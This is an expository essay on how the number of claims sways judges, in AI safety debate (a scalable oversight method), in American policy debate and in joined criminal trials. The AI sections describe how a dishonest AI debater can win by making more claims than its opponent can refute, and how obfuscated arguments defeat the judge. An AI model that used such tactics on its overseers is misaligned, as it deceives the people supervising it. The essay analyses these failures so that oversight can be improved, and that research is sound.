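# How human judges cope with the number of claims in debates used to oversee AI

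## How a judged debate works, and what winning by volume means

In AI safety research, debate is a method for overseeing AI systems that have more knowledge than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model used in place of one. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly.

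Debate is meant to address a problem in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that raters like. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a person could quickly judge a few lines in which a second AI claims to have found a flaw. Shah and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, planned to focus mainly on debate in their work on methods that use AI to help human raters. They also warned that tired or unmotivated raters may use the rule of thumb that longer is better. A debate judge who does the same will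 reward the side that says more, so systems trained to win will learn to say more.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the method as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents improve by playing against copies of themselves.

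In one example, two agents debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one agent has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Neither agent lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too big to show anyone, and the debate follows one path through it. If both agents are strong and each picks its best reply at every turn, how that path ends is evidence about the whole tree.

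Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number. Bob thinks the total is wrong, so Alice must give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob says which total is wrong. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 halvings, and the judge tests one number instead of the whole range.

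The reward for winning makes honesty the best strategy only if, in the proposal's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question, since it might hold in some settings and fail in others. In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels from each image of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Each program revealed three pixels, so neither could win by showing more.

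### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy with both human experts and an AI model. Judges answered hard questions about short stories they could not read, and the consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn and the consultant up to 1,500, so the judge got the same amount of argument per round either way. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

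Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also has to assess one unreliable source that nobody contradicts. Everyday use of AI is similar, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Even so, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) says consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

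*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) makes a stricter comparison, between debate and "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two one-sided cases together, one for each answer, neither written in reply to the other. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy measures what refutation adds. The comparison matters for the number of claims because one side makes all the claims in an ordinary consultancy, while both sides make them in a double consultancy and none are answered.

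### When one flaw is enough

Under the 2018 proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Irving and colleagues contrasted this with competitive debate, where judges penalise a team that fails to respond to every argument and can count an unanswered one as a concession. They chose their rule to keep the debate on a single path through the tree. If debaters had to answer every argument, the debate would branch again and the judge would have to read the whole tree.

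They suspected that judges would find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one. Whether that is a mistake depends on how Bob's points support his answer.

If the answer depends on every claim, the rule is sound. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal example. To show what a logic circuit outputs for a given input, Alice writes down the value at every gate. Bob either accepts all the values or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that gate's value against its inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. If the final value is false,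 at least one gate's value must not follow from its inputs, and Bob needs to point to only one such gate, so Alice gains no advantage from making a million statements.

Independent reasons work differently. Suppose Bob offers five reasons for choosing Bali: the beaches, the food, the prices, the weather and a direct flight. Alice proves that there is no direct flight. A judge who only wants to pick the better holiday should discard that reason and weigh the other four. Alice wins on that refutation alone only if the judge also follows a rule that one false claim loses the debate. The 2018 proposal suggests something similar, that judges punish statements the other side has exposed as misleading, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. The circuit protocol includes the rule, since its judge decides against Alice for any misstated gate, even one that made no difference to the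 output.

If a single caught error loses the debate, making more claims is riskier. Suppose a debater gets one claim in 20 wrong, at random, and the opponent catches every error. The debater has about a 70% chance of making seven claims without an error, but only about a 21% chance of making thirty. The rule also punishes honest debaters who make mistakes, so Michael and colleagues relaxed it. Their debaters sometimes misread the story, and judges could not always tell whether a statement was a lie. The researchers told judges just to report how probable each answer was, but judges still heavily penalized anyone caught in an obvious lie.

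For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested a more lenient rule. Debaters would state their confidence in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated that confidence. They thought this rule would need experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

All of this assumes that the opponent can find the flaw and hold the other side to it. Some long arguments, called obfuscated arguments, contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. In the early free-text debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI, described in *Writeup*, debaters often failed to hold the other side to a flaw. A side can also make thirty true but trivial claims without breaking any rule against falsehood, and its opponent will have no flaw to expose. *When Honesty is Not Enough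 in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can produce the correct verdict from accurate statements and still leave open what else the transcript conveys.

### What one speech can answer

A claim is a statement that a debater offers in support of one side and that someone could check or dispute on its own. Claim volume is the number of claims one side presents to the judge. It can matter even when every claim is weak, because making a claim usually takes less time than refuting it.

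In an illustrative debate, each side speaks for 300 seconds, and a claim takes 10 seconds to assert and 40 seconds to refute. The first speaker makes 30 claims. The opponent refutes seven and runs out of time during the eighth, which leaves 23 claims unrefuted and no time to argue for the other side.

Longer speeches do not help, because the share of claims that gets an answer depends only on the ratio between the time needed to make a claim and the time needed to answer one, here one to four. With 600 seconds each, the first speaker makes 60 claims and the opponent answers 15, leaving 45 unanswered. Kovařík and Carey (2019) show in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that the ratio can be much worse. In their mathematical model of debate, a dishonest debater can keep raising misleading points that each take the honest side several rounds to explain away, until the judge runs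 out of patience.

The judge's rule determines how much the 23 unanswered claims matter. If each one counts as conceded, the first speaker is far ahead. If a speaker loses the debate for one exposed falsehood, the opponent can use 40 seconds to expose a single false claim and the other 260 to make a positive case.

The obvious remedy is a claim budget, a cap on how many claims, words, pages or minutes each side may use. At these speeds, a limit of seven claims would let the opponent answer every claim. But a budget can also hurt the side that is right. Kovařík and Carey consider a statement that is true only if every condition on a list holds. The honest debater has to show that every condition holds, while the opponent can win by saying nothing useful. If the debate is even one round shorter than the list, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible.

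### When more claims should persuade

A judge who moves towards the side with more claims is sometimes right to do so. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed opponents. In an example from their paper *Debates and Decisions*, a decision has five aspects, each of which favours one of two outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that most aspects favour. Debaters can reveal only aspects that really do favour their side. If they may reveal as many as they like, the listener can always find the right outcome by counting. Counting becomes unreliable when the listener has time for only a few aspects.

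Most claims are less conclusive than that, and probability theory gives the weight they deserve. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a claim is to turn up if the side making it is right than if it is wrong. When claims are independent, their ratios multiply. (Kovařík and Carey write this as a sum of logarithms, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose each claim is 1.5 times as likely to be available to the true side as to the false side, and the judge starts at even odds. One claim moves the odds to 1.5 to 1. Five independent claims move them to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% probability that the side making them is right. Claims from the other side pull the odds back, so five against three leaves 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. Five rewordings of one reason are not independent, so together they move the odds only to 1.5 to 1.

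If either side can always produce five claims, the probability of hearing five claims from Alice is 1 whether she is right or wrong. The ratio is therefore 1, the odds stay even, and the judge learns nothing from the number of claims. This assumption seems more natural for a fluent AI system, which can write a fifth reason about as easily as a first.

The problem remains even when every claim is true. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond, who says only true things but leaves some out. A sequel, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives an example where the odds can be calculated. A coin lands on one side two times in three, but nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. The right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.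 Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so if the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that it does. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 for heads, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips 70% of the time.

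A judge who updates as though nobody had selected the evidence will multiply the odds by 1.5 for every claim. Kovařík and Carey include such a judge in their model. A side that can generate claims at will can move this judge to any odds it likes. The result is a volume-driven win, a verdict that goes to a side because it made more claims, even though the claims did not justify the verdict.

### A test for volume bias

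Win rates alone cannot show whether a side won by volume. If the side with more claims wins 70% of debates, the judges may be swayed by the number of claims, or the side that is right may have more to say. An experimenter can separate these explanations by setting the number of claims independently of which side is right, so that the correct side has more claims in some debates and the wrong side has more in others. If verdicts move towards the side with more claims in both cases, the number of claims is influencing the judges.

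*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used this design for debates about detective stories with known culprits. One of its changes gave an extra supporting reason sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect.

Studies should report accuracy separately for debates where the correct side makes more claims and debates where the wrong side does, because the average can hide the effect completely. For example, judges might be right 70% of the time when both sides make equally many claims, 80% when the correct side makes more, and 60% when the wrong side makes more. If the last two cases are equally common, their average is still 70%, even though the extra claims changed one verdict in ten.

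When a judge moves toward the side that makes more claims, the cause may be the length or quality of the argument rather than the number of claims. More claims usually means more words, so the shift may come from length unless the experimenter holds length constant. A strong new reason for the correct side should also move a judge, and even the wrong side can have real evidence in its favour, so the cleanest test adds claims that provide almost no evidence. Outside the laboratory, advocates choose how many claims to make, and those with strong cases may choose differently from those with weak ones, so even a large set of records of who won is poor evidence about the effect of volume.

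## American policy debate: fast speech, note-taking and unanswered arguments

Policy debate, which is popular in American high schools and colleges, is a contest between two teams of two students. The affirmative team proposes a government policy that falls under the year's topic, and the negative team argues against it. In the 2000–01 season, college teams debated whether the United States should substantially increase its development assistance to the Greater Horn of Africa. In the final of that season's National Debate Tournament, a national college championship, the University of Iowa argued for AIDS prevention programmes in Uganda, and Emory University questioned whether medical programmes counted as development assistance. The judges voted 3–2 for Iowa (National Debate Tournament, 2001).

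Tournaments assign sides regardless of what debaters believe, and the judge votes for the team that debated better. Iowa's victory did not settle whether the programmes were a good idea, and no answer key could show that the two dissenting judges were wrong. Judges in policy debate have long faced more claims than they can easily handle, but their decisions cannot show how often the number of claims leads them to a false conclusion.

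### The speeches and the flow

Each debater gives one long speech, called a constructive, and one shorter speech, called a rebuttal. The usual lengths in minutes are:

| Order | Team | Speech | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affirmative | Constructive | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | Negative | Constructive | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | Affirmative | Constructive | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | Negative | Constructive | 8 | 9 |
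| 5 | Negative | Rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | Affirmative | Rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | Negative | Rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | Affirmative | Rebuttal | 5 | 6 |

After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. In college debate in the early 1970s, a negative team that wanted to know more about the plan listed its questions in a speech and waited for the next affirmative speaker to answer them. The National Debate Tournament adopted cross-examination only in 1976.

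Judges and debaters both keep a written record called the flow. They divide a sheet into columns, one for each speech, note every argument in shorthand, and write the reply next to it. A blank space beside an argument means nobody answered it. Debaters call this a dropped argument, and by convention the judge treats it as conceded, even if the judge disagrees with it. The novelist Ben Lerner, a former high school debater, writes in *The Topeka School* that a dropped argument, "no matter its quality, its content, is conceded". The passage is reprinted in *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), a post on the debate blog The 3NR.

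The convention stops judges from voting on their own opinions and makes debaters respond to each other. It also suits the flow, because a judge can see there at a glance whether a reply exists but has to think about whether it is any good.

A team can concede an argument and still win the round. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, if the affirmative never denies that executions console victims' families, a judge might accept that claim and still vote affirmative because the execution of innocent people matters more.

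### Why more arguments help

Suppose the first negative speaker in a high school round raises ten separate objections to the plan in an eight-minute speech. The next affirmative speaker also has eight minutes, which leaves at most an average of 48 seconds to answer each objection. The negative team then checks its flow (its notes on the round), picks the two objections that got the weakest answers, and abandons the other eight. It has two speeches in a row, 13 minutes in all, to develop those two, and the affirmative has five minutes to reply.

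Cheshier (2003), then director of debate at Georgia State University, described this tactic in a column of advice for students. A negative speaker would present ten positions, planning to keep only those the affirmative had answered worst. An affirmative speaker who normally answered five or six major arguments might have to answer fifteen.

This tactic works even if a claim takes no longer to make than to refute. In the example, both sides spent 48 seconds on each objection. The negative gained because it chose which objections to pursue after hearing the replies, while the affirmative had to divide its time without knowing which ones would matter. In the AI version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the tactic would lose because switching to a different argument counts as admitting defeat.

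Abandoning an objection can hurt the team that raised it in policy debate too. Suppose the negative says that the plan will damage the economy, and the affirmative answers that it will help the economy. If the negative then drops the subject, the affirmative has an unanswered reason to adopt the plan. The safest extra objections are therefore ones that the other team can neutralise but not turn into reasons for the plan.

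Speed increases the advantage. A negative speaker who talks 50% faster can make fifteen objections instead of ten, and an affirmative speaker who keeps to the old pace then has 32 seconds to answer each. Debaters use "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading", to mean speaking so fast that the other team cannot answer everything. The obvious response is to speed up as well, which restores the balance between the teams but gives the judge 50% more arguments to follow.

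Cheshier compared the result to a tragedy of the commons. Each debater gains by going faster, and no individual judge has much reason to slow them down. A time limit only weakly limits the number of claims, because debaters can fit more into each minute.

The evidence that dropped arguments decide rounds is testimony from debaters and coaches. Cheshier remembered losing to a top-ten college team after failing to cover everything in one speech, and wrote that novices feel stupid when a judge tells them they lost because they dropped the third answer. Accounts like these show that teams try to win on dropped arguments and that debaters fear this tactic, but not how many rounds it decides.

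### How fast debaters speak

Complaints about speed are more than a century old. In another post, The 3NR (2020) found many of today's criticisms in a 1918 article by Lindsley, a University of Minnesota professor who was unhappy with how debaters delivered their speeches.

Measured speaking rates rose sharply after the Second World War. Southworth's retrospective on the National Debate Tournament, *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* (1996), gives just over 200 words per minute for 1949 and 318 for 1990. An eight-minute speech contains 1,600 words at 200 words per minute and about 2,540 at 318, which would take almost 13 minutes to deliver at the slower rate.

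The number of quotations that debaters read aloud as evidence rose much faster. Southworth, who debated in the 1969 tournament and later coached and judged, remembered a round that year in which Harvard read 32 quotations and Houston 30, which seemed a lot at the time. In the 1984 final, the four debaters read 192. Two rebuttals in that final contained 26 between them, more than all eight speeches in the 1949 or 1952 final. Southworth calculated that by 1990 debaters were reading seven times as many quotations as in 1949, although they were speaking only about 1.6 times as fast. They must therefore also have given more of each speech to quotations, or read shorter ones.

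Debaters may have stopped getting faster. Cheshier wrote in 2003 that debate was no faster than it had been twenty years earlier, though this was a coach's impression and not a measurement.

Ordinary listeners prefer much slower speech than debaters use. *A Correlational Study of Listening Rate* cites an experiment by Hutton in which listeners preferred 163 words per minute. In another experiment, Foulke and Sticht (1966) let 100 college students adjust the speed of a moderately difficult recording, and they chose an average of 207 words per minute. The debaters of 1990 spoke about 54% faster than the students' average. But people can understand speech that is faster than they prefer, and these students were not experienced judges taking notes on a topic they had heard all season. The figures suggest that a newcomer would struggle, but they don't measure how much a trained judge misses.

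### Does speed win rounds?

One study tested the hypotheses that tournament success goes with fast speech, large amounts of evidence and heavy use of jargon, and that these three habits go together. The results supported none of the hypotheses.

That result casts doubt on the claim that the fastest team wins, but it does not show that speed is useless. If nearly everyone at a tournament already speaks fast, the remaining differences may be too small to matter, even though a slow team would be at a serious disadvantage. Even if faster teams had won more often, speed might not have been the reason, because the debaters who practise most are likely to be both faster and better.

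Disagreement between judges is a rougher clue, since judges who catch different arguments in a fast speech should sometimes reach different verdicts. Panels of five or seven judges decided the 26 elimination debates at the 2001 National Debate Tournament. Ten panels were unanimous and 16 split, nine of them by three votes to two. Two judges picked at random from the same panel would have agreed about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if every judge had tossed a coin. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2022* (2022) shows a similar pattern two decades later, with split decisions in all four debates that took the winning Dartmouth team to the final.

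These were close contests between strong teams, and careful judges might have disagreed about them at any speed. Measuring how much speed contributes to the disagreement would require giving comparable panels the same arguments at a slower pace. Agreement would not prove that the judges were right either, because five judges could vote the same way after all treating a weak argument as conceded.

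### How judges cope

Judges can read the quoted evidence after a debate, so they do not have to catch every word as it is spoken. When Southworth was a student, judges never did this, but by 1975 almost all of them did so before deciding. Reading the quotations lets a judge check them directly instead of relying on a few hurried words in the notes.

Southworth suspected that this made the underlying problem worse, because debaters had more reason to put evidence into the round once judges were willing to read it afterwards. Tournaments also began to let teams rank judges by preference, and Southworth noted that teams favoured those who read the evidence.

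Many judges publish a statement of how they decide, known as a judging philosophy, so that debaters can adapt before the round. *Judge Philosophies* contains examples from a college circuit that includes one-on-one debate. Brent Mitchell, an assistant coach at the University of Central Missouri, could usually keep up with fast speech but warned debaters that his pen on the table probably meant they were going too fast. In another set of philosophies, Amanda Stauder, a former college debater, promised to tell debaters if they were too fast or too hard to understand. Both judges gave their signals during the speech, when debaters could still slow down.

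The harder problem arises when a judge has missed an argument and the other team has not answered it. Cheshier suggested that a debater who could not understand an opponent's answer should say so, refuse to reply to it, and ask the judge whether incomprehensible speech deserves a reward. Cheshier thought few judges would dare to vote on an argument after that, but had never seen a student bold enough to try it. Cheshier considered complaining about speed in general a waste of time, because most judges would not vote against a team just for being fast.

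Some coaches would go further and let judges discount an unanswered claim even when they understood it. The National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* describes a hypothetical round that the negative is winning, except that it never answered the affirmative's claim that preventing extinction outweighs everything else because trillions of future people would otherwise never experience happiness. The affirmative read no evidence for the rest of its extinction argument. According to the essay, a judge who votes affirmative is "rewarding poor argumentation in the name of neutrality", while voting negative means accepting that some intervention is necessary.

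The case for the stricter convention is that intervention has no clear limit. A judge who may discount a claim for lack of support may also discount one that merely sounds wrong, and debaters cannot answer an objection they never hear. The essay acknowledges that Public Forum debaters, who compete in one of the slower formats described below, take this worry seriously, and that "interventionist" is among the worst things they can call a judge. A middle course is to excuse the other team from replying only when a claim comes with no reason. A team then gains nothing by adding twenty unsupported assertions, even if the other team never answers them, but twenty claims with a sentence of evidence each would still count if unanswered.

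Debaters also cope in ways that reduce the number of claims the judge has to weigh. Cheshier advised students facing a much faster team to give their four best answers to an argument, not all fifteen in their notes, and to answer several related points together. In cross-examination, Cheshier advised them to quote an unclear phrase back to the speaker and ask what it meant. Cheshier also recommended speaking noticeably more slowly than the opponent, so that the judge could not blame both teams for the confusion. This is a coach's advice, and Cheshier offered no record of how often it worked.

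### The argument over fast debate

Defenders of fast debate say that it lets students cover more material and explore a subject in more depth than they could in slow speeches meant to persuade a general audience. Debaters also learn to prioritise, because with fifteen arguments to answer in a few minutes, they have to decide quickly which ones could lose them the round. Cheshier sympathised with students who lost to faster teams but told them that speed was rarely the whole explanation, since a fast opponent also exposes poor preparation.

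Slower debate had faults too. In 1948, three leading college coaches listed the worst habits of debaters, and each put a different one first: too little research, repeated assertion without proof, and sweeping conclusions from thin evidence. Southworth thought these coaches would have admired 1990s students' skill at research but not their ability to communicate it.

Critics argue that policy debate no longer trains people to persuade anyone outside it. In a dissertation on how judges decide college debates, Corbit (2017) reported that many scholars had come to see the activity as closed to outsiders and no longer educationally useful. A former high school debater, writing in the Jesuit magazine *America* (2017), blamed the conventions of school debate for encouraging the divisions in American politics. Lerner's novel compares spreading to the warnings at the end of drug advertisements, which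 disclose the risks but are read too fast to take in easily.

Both sides rely mainly on experience, and they disagree partly about what debate is for. A student may learn a great deal from a round that would be a terrible way to inform a judge. But the judge's understanding is what counts when debate is used to find out which answer is true.

### Slower formats

Debate organisations have repeatedly created events to escape the speed of policy debate. Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that emphasises ethical values, began around 1980. Baldwin (2003) complained that many of its students spoke too quickly for "normal educated listeners" to understand. The 3NR wrote in 2020 that Lincoln-Douglas was often as fast as policy debate.

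College organisers have tried to restrain fast speech and heavy use of evidence through the rules. According to the University of Lynchburg's *Competitive Tournament Events*, the college version of Lincoln-Douglas requires that "speech delivery and quantity of evidence should not be excessive." Judges may warn a debater who speaks too rapidly. If the debater ignores the warning, the rules strongly encourage the judge to record a loss, even if that debater otherwise won on the arguments. If both debaters ignore warnings, both can lose. This rule is much stronger than a time limit because a debater can lose the round for speaking too fast. But judges have to enforce it, and a judge who can follow fast speech has little reason to do so.

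Public Forum, a two-against-two format for schools, followed in the early 2000s. Its founders wanted debates that ordinary people could judge. Minutes printed in *Rostrum (2003)*, a magazine for debate coaches, strongly encouraged tournaments to use judges from the community and told judges to ignore new arguments in the final speech. Ignoring new arguments limits the number of arguments judges must consider when the other side has least chance to reply. The Chandler Unified School District's *Public Forum Debate Judging*, a guide that quotes the ballot, tells judges to "assess the debaters on the quality of the arguments they make".

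Speeches are also shorter in Public Forum debate, where each team has 13 minutes of speaking time, half as much as in a high school policy round, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot*. The two teams also share nine minutes of questioning, or 35 minutes for every 100 minutes of speeches, compared with 23 in policy debate. The teams still argue assigned positions in a sense, because they do not know their side or speaking order until a coin flip just before the round, according to the association's *Judging Debate*.

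None of this kept Public Forum slow. The 3NR reported in 2020 that many of its debates had become as fast as policy debates, and concluded that attempts to restrain speed had "largely failed". This is one experienced observer's judgement, not a survey of speaking rates, but Baldwin had described Lincoln-Douglas speeding up in the same way 17 years earlier. In 2016 organisers tried again with a format called Big Questions, whose rules required a conversational speed and tone.

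British Parliamentary debate limits the amount of material in a different way. Colorado College's *Debate & Speech* describes a format in which four teams of two compete, two teams on each side, and each debater gives one seven-minute speech. Debaters learn the topic only 15 minutes beforehand and may talk only to their partners while they prepare, so they have little chance to collect many quotations. The speaking order also makes it harder to benefit from dropped arguments, because the first team on each side finishes speaking by the halfway point and cannot later build on what its opponents missed. The format does not directly limit how fast debaters talk.

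Some debate is still slow. Ethos Debate, a coaching company, advises students in a Christian league whose judges may object to 140 words per minute, less than half the rate that Southworth reported for 1990. One of its coaches told students to cut words from their prepared speeches until the complaints stopped, then calculate the rate and stay below it for the rest of the season. The coach once had to reduce a speech to 90 words per minute. In this league the judges set the limit, and the founders of Public Forum had hoped for something similar when they asked for judges from the community. Judges with years of practice can follow far more, which gives debaters who know this a good reason to say more.

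## Trials and appeals: limits on charges, claims, pages and time

Unlike a policy debate, a criminal trial has a correct answer, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. Jurors almost never learn afterwards whether they got it right. Researchers can, however, count the charges in a trial. A US federal prosecutor may bring one charge or several, and may try several together if they come from the same act, form part of a common plan, or are similar crimes. Lawyers call this joinder. Each added charge gives the defence another accusation to answer in front of the same jury.

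### Several charges in one trial

*The Impact of Joinder and Severance on Federal Criminal Cases* (Leipold and Abbasi, 2006) describes a hypothetical defendant, Dave, who robbed two banks and is on trial for robbing four. Dave fears that proof of the two robberies he committed will lead the jury to convict him of the other two as well. In *United States v. Foutz* (1976), a federal appeals court named three ways this could happen. Jurors might mix up the evidence for different charges, add it together so that several weak cases seem like one strong case, or decide from the list of charges that the defendant is the criminal type.

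Psychologists have tested this with simulated juries. Tanford (1985), in *Decision-Making Processes in Joined Criminal Trials*, showed jurors a videotaped trial containing the same "target offense", either on its own or with two others. Because the experimenter sets the number of charges, any difference in verdicts cannot be explained by defendants with three charges being guiltier than defendants with one. Tanford, Penrod and Collins (1985), in *Decision Making in Joined Criminal Trials*, ran a similar comparison with 374 students, who were more likely to convict on a charge when it was tried with others, particularly when it came third, after the evidence on the other two. *Reducing Biases in Joined Criminal Offenses* describes the same tendency in the individual verdicts of people qualified for jury service.

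Leipold and Abbasi summarise a 1985 experiment in which the psychologists Greene and Loftus also found that mock jurors convicted more often on a charge when they heard it alongside another. The jurors rated a defendant facing several charges as less likeable, less believable and more dangerous. Greene and Loftus could not tell whether this low opinion of the defendant caused the guilty verdicts or followed from them. They saw little sign that jurors had confused the evidence, though the jurors had relatively little to remember.

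Judges usually respond to the risk by telling jurors to consider each charge separately. In Greene and Loftus's experiment, this instruction did not remove the effect, no matter when jurors heard it. Tanford and Penrod had tested a very strong version a year earlier, and it made no difference to verdicts. Instructions did reduce the effect in the 1985 experiment with 374 students. On this evidence, asking a judge to ignore the number of accusations is not a reliable remedy.

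These experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because a second charge brings its own evidence. Someone who robbed one bank is probably more likely than a random person to have robbed another. US law generally forbids jurors to reason this way, mainly because it is unfair to convict people for their character. A juror who does it anyway may still reach a more accurate verdict.

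A cleaner test varies the number of arguments about a single charge, so that participants have no other crimes to consider. In a simulated trial in 1974, Calder, Insko and Yandell varied how many arguments the prosecution and the defence gave, and found that a side was more persuasive when it gave more arguments. But if each argument was a real reason, participants were right to move somewhat towards the side with more.

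### Are defendants with more charges guiltier?

Prosecutors in real cases choose how many charges to bring, and they may bring more when they have more evidence. Leipold and Abbasi looked for an effect of joinder in the records of 19,808 defendants tried in US federal courts whose cases ended between 1999 and 2003. They counted only the verdict on the most serious charge, because counting a conviction on any charge would have automatically raised the conviction rate for defendants with more charges. For example, if a prosecutor has a 68% chance of proving each of two unrelated charges, the chance of proving at least one is about 90%.

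Courts convicted 68% of defendants with one charge, 82% of those with two and 88% of those with three. Further charges made little difference. Among defendants tried without co-defendants, the conviction rate was 67% for one charge and 85% for several. Half of this 18-percentage-point gap disappeared when Leipold and Abbasi accounted for whether a judge or a jury had decided the case. After they also adjusted for the type and seriousness of the crime, the kind of defence lawyer and the region, the estimated rates were 76% for one charge and 85% for several.

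The remaining 9 percentage points could still come from stronger evidence in the cases with several charges. Suppose verdicts depend only on the evidence, not on the number of charges, and courts convict in 90% of strong cases and 60% of weak ones. If 53% of single-charge cases and 83% of cases with several charges are strong, the conviction rates will be 76% and 85%, which is the same 9-point gap. Leipold and Abbasi had no measure of the strength of the evidence, and the public records left out defendants' criminal histories.

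Leipold and Abbasi offered one argument against this explanation. If single-charge cases were much weaker, those defendants should have been more willing to risk a trial, but 88% of them pleaded guilty, compared with 91% of lone defendants with several charges. The argument is weaker than it seems, because plea rates depend on what prosecutors offer as well as on the odds at trial, which makes them a poor guide to those odds. Leipold and Abbasi had also predicted that if joinder made conviction at trial more likely, defendants with several charges would plead guilty much more often, but these defendants did so only slightly more often.

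The experiments therefore give better evidence that joinder raises the chance of conviction, while the federal records show only that the effect in real courts could be as large as 9 percentage points. Co-defendants made almost no difference to the adjusted rates. A defendant with one charge had a 76% chance of conviction when tried alone and 74% when tried with others. Leipold and Abbasi took this to mean that the danger comes from evidence against the defendant on other matters rather than from being tried with other suspects.

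Extra charges can occasionally help the defence. If a defendant discredits the prosecution on one important point, jurors may begin to doubt the other charges too. When the charges are tried together, the defence has to do this only once, rather than in a separate trial for each charge.

### Are professional judges harder to sway?

Legal tradition holds that judges are better than jurors at ignoring improper evidence. Leipold and Abbasi compared federal jury trials with trials in which the defendant chose to have a judge decide the case alone. For defendants without co-defendants, the conviction rate before juries was 81% with one charge and 88% with several, while the rate before judges was 53% with one charge and 65% with several.

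The odds of conviction rose by nearly the same factor before juries (about 1.7) and judges (about 1.6). The rise in the conviction rate looks bigger for judges, but they started from a much lower rate. These figures do not show that judges are better than juries at resisting the effect of extra charges. They are only weak evidence that judges are equally susceptible, because judges mostly heard minor offences and the strength of the evidence may have differed in these trials too.

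Experiments on judges have concentrated on other mistakes. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, argue that judges usually start with an intuitive answer and only sometimes correct it by careful reasoning. They gave Florida trial judges a test of three questions, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the judges had to work out the price of the ball. Of the 252 judges who answered every question, 69% said 10 cents; the right answer is 5 cents. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, between the averages for students at Michigan and Harvard.

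In another experiment, judges set damages for a man who had lost an arm in a road accident. Some learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, a figure that should not affect the damages. They awarded an average of $2.21 million, compared with $808,000 from judges who had heard only that he wanted a significant payment. The median awards were closer, at $1 million and $700,000.

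An argument that judges had rejected could also influence them. In a similar case, the defendant asked for dismissal on the ground that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. All but two of the judges thought this request had no merit, but judges who had to rule on it awarded $882,000 on average, while those who had never heard it awarded $1.249 million. The low number probably caused the difference, and a weak argument without a number might have had no effect.

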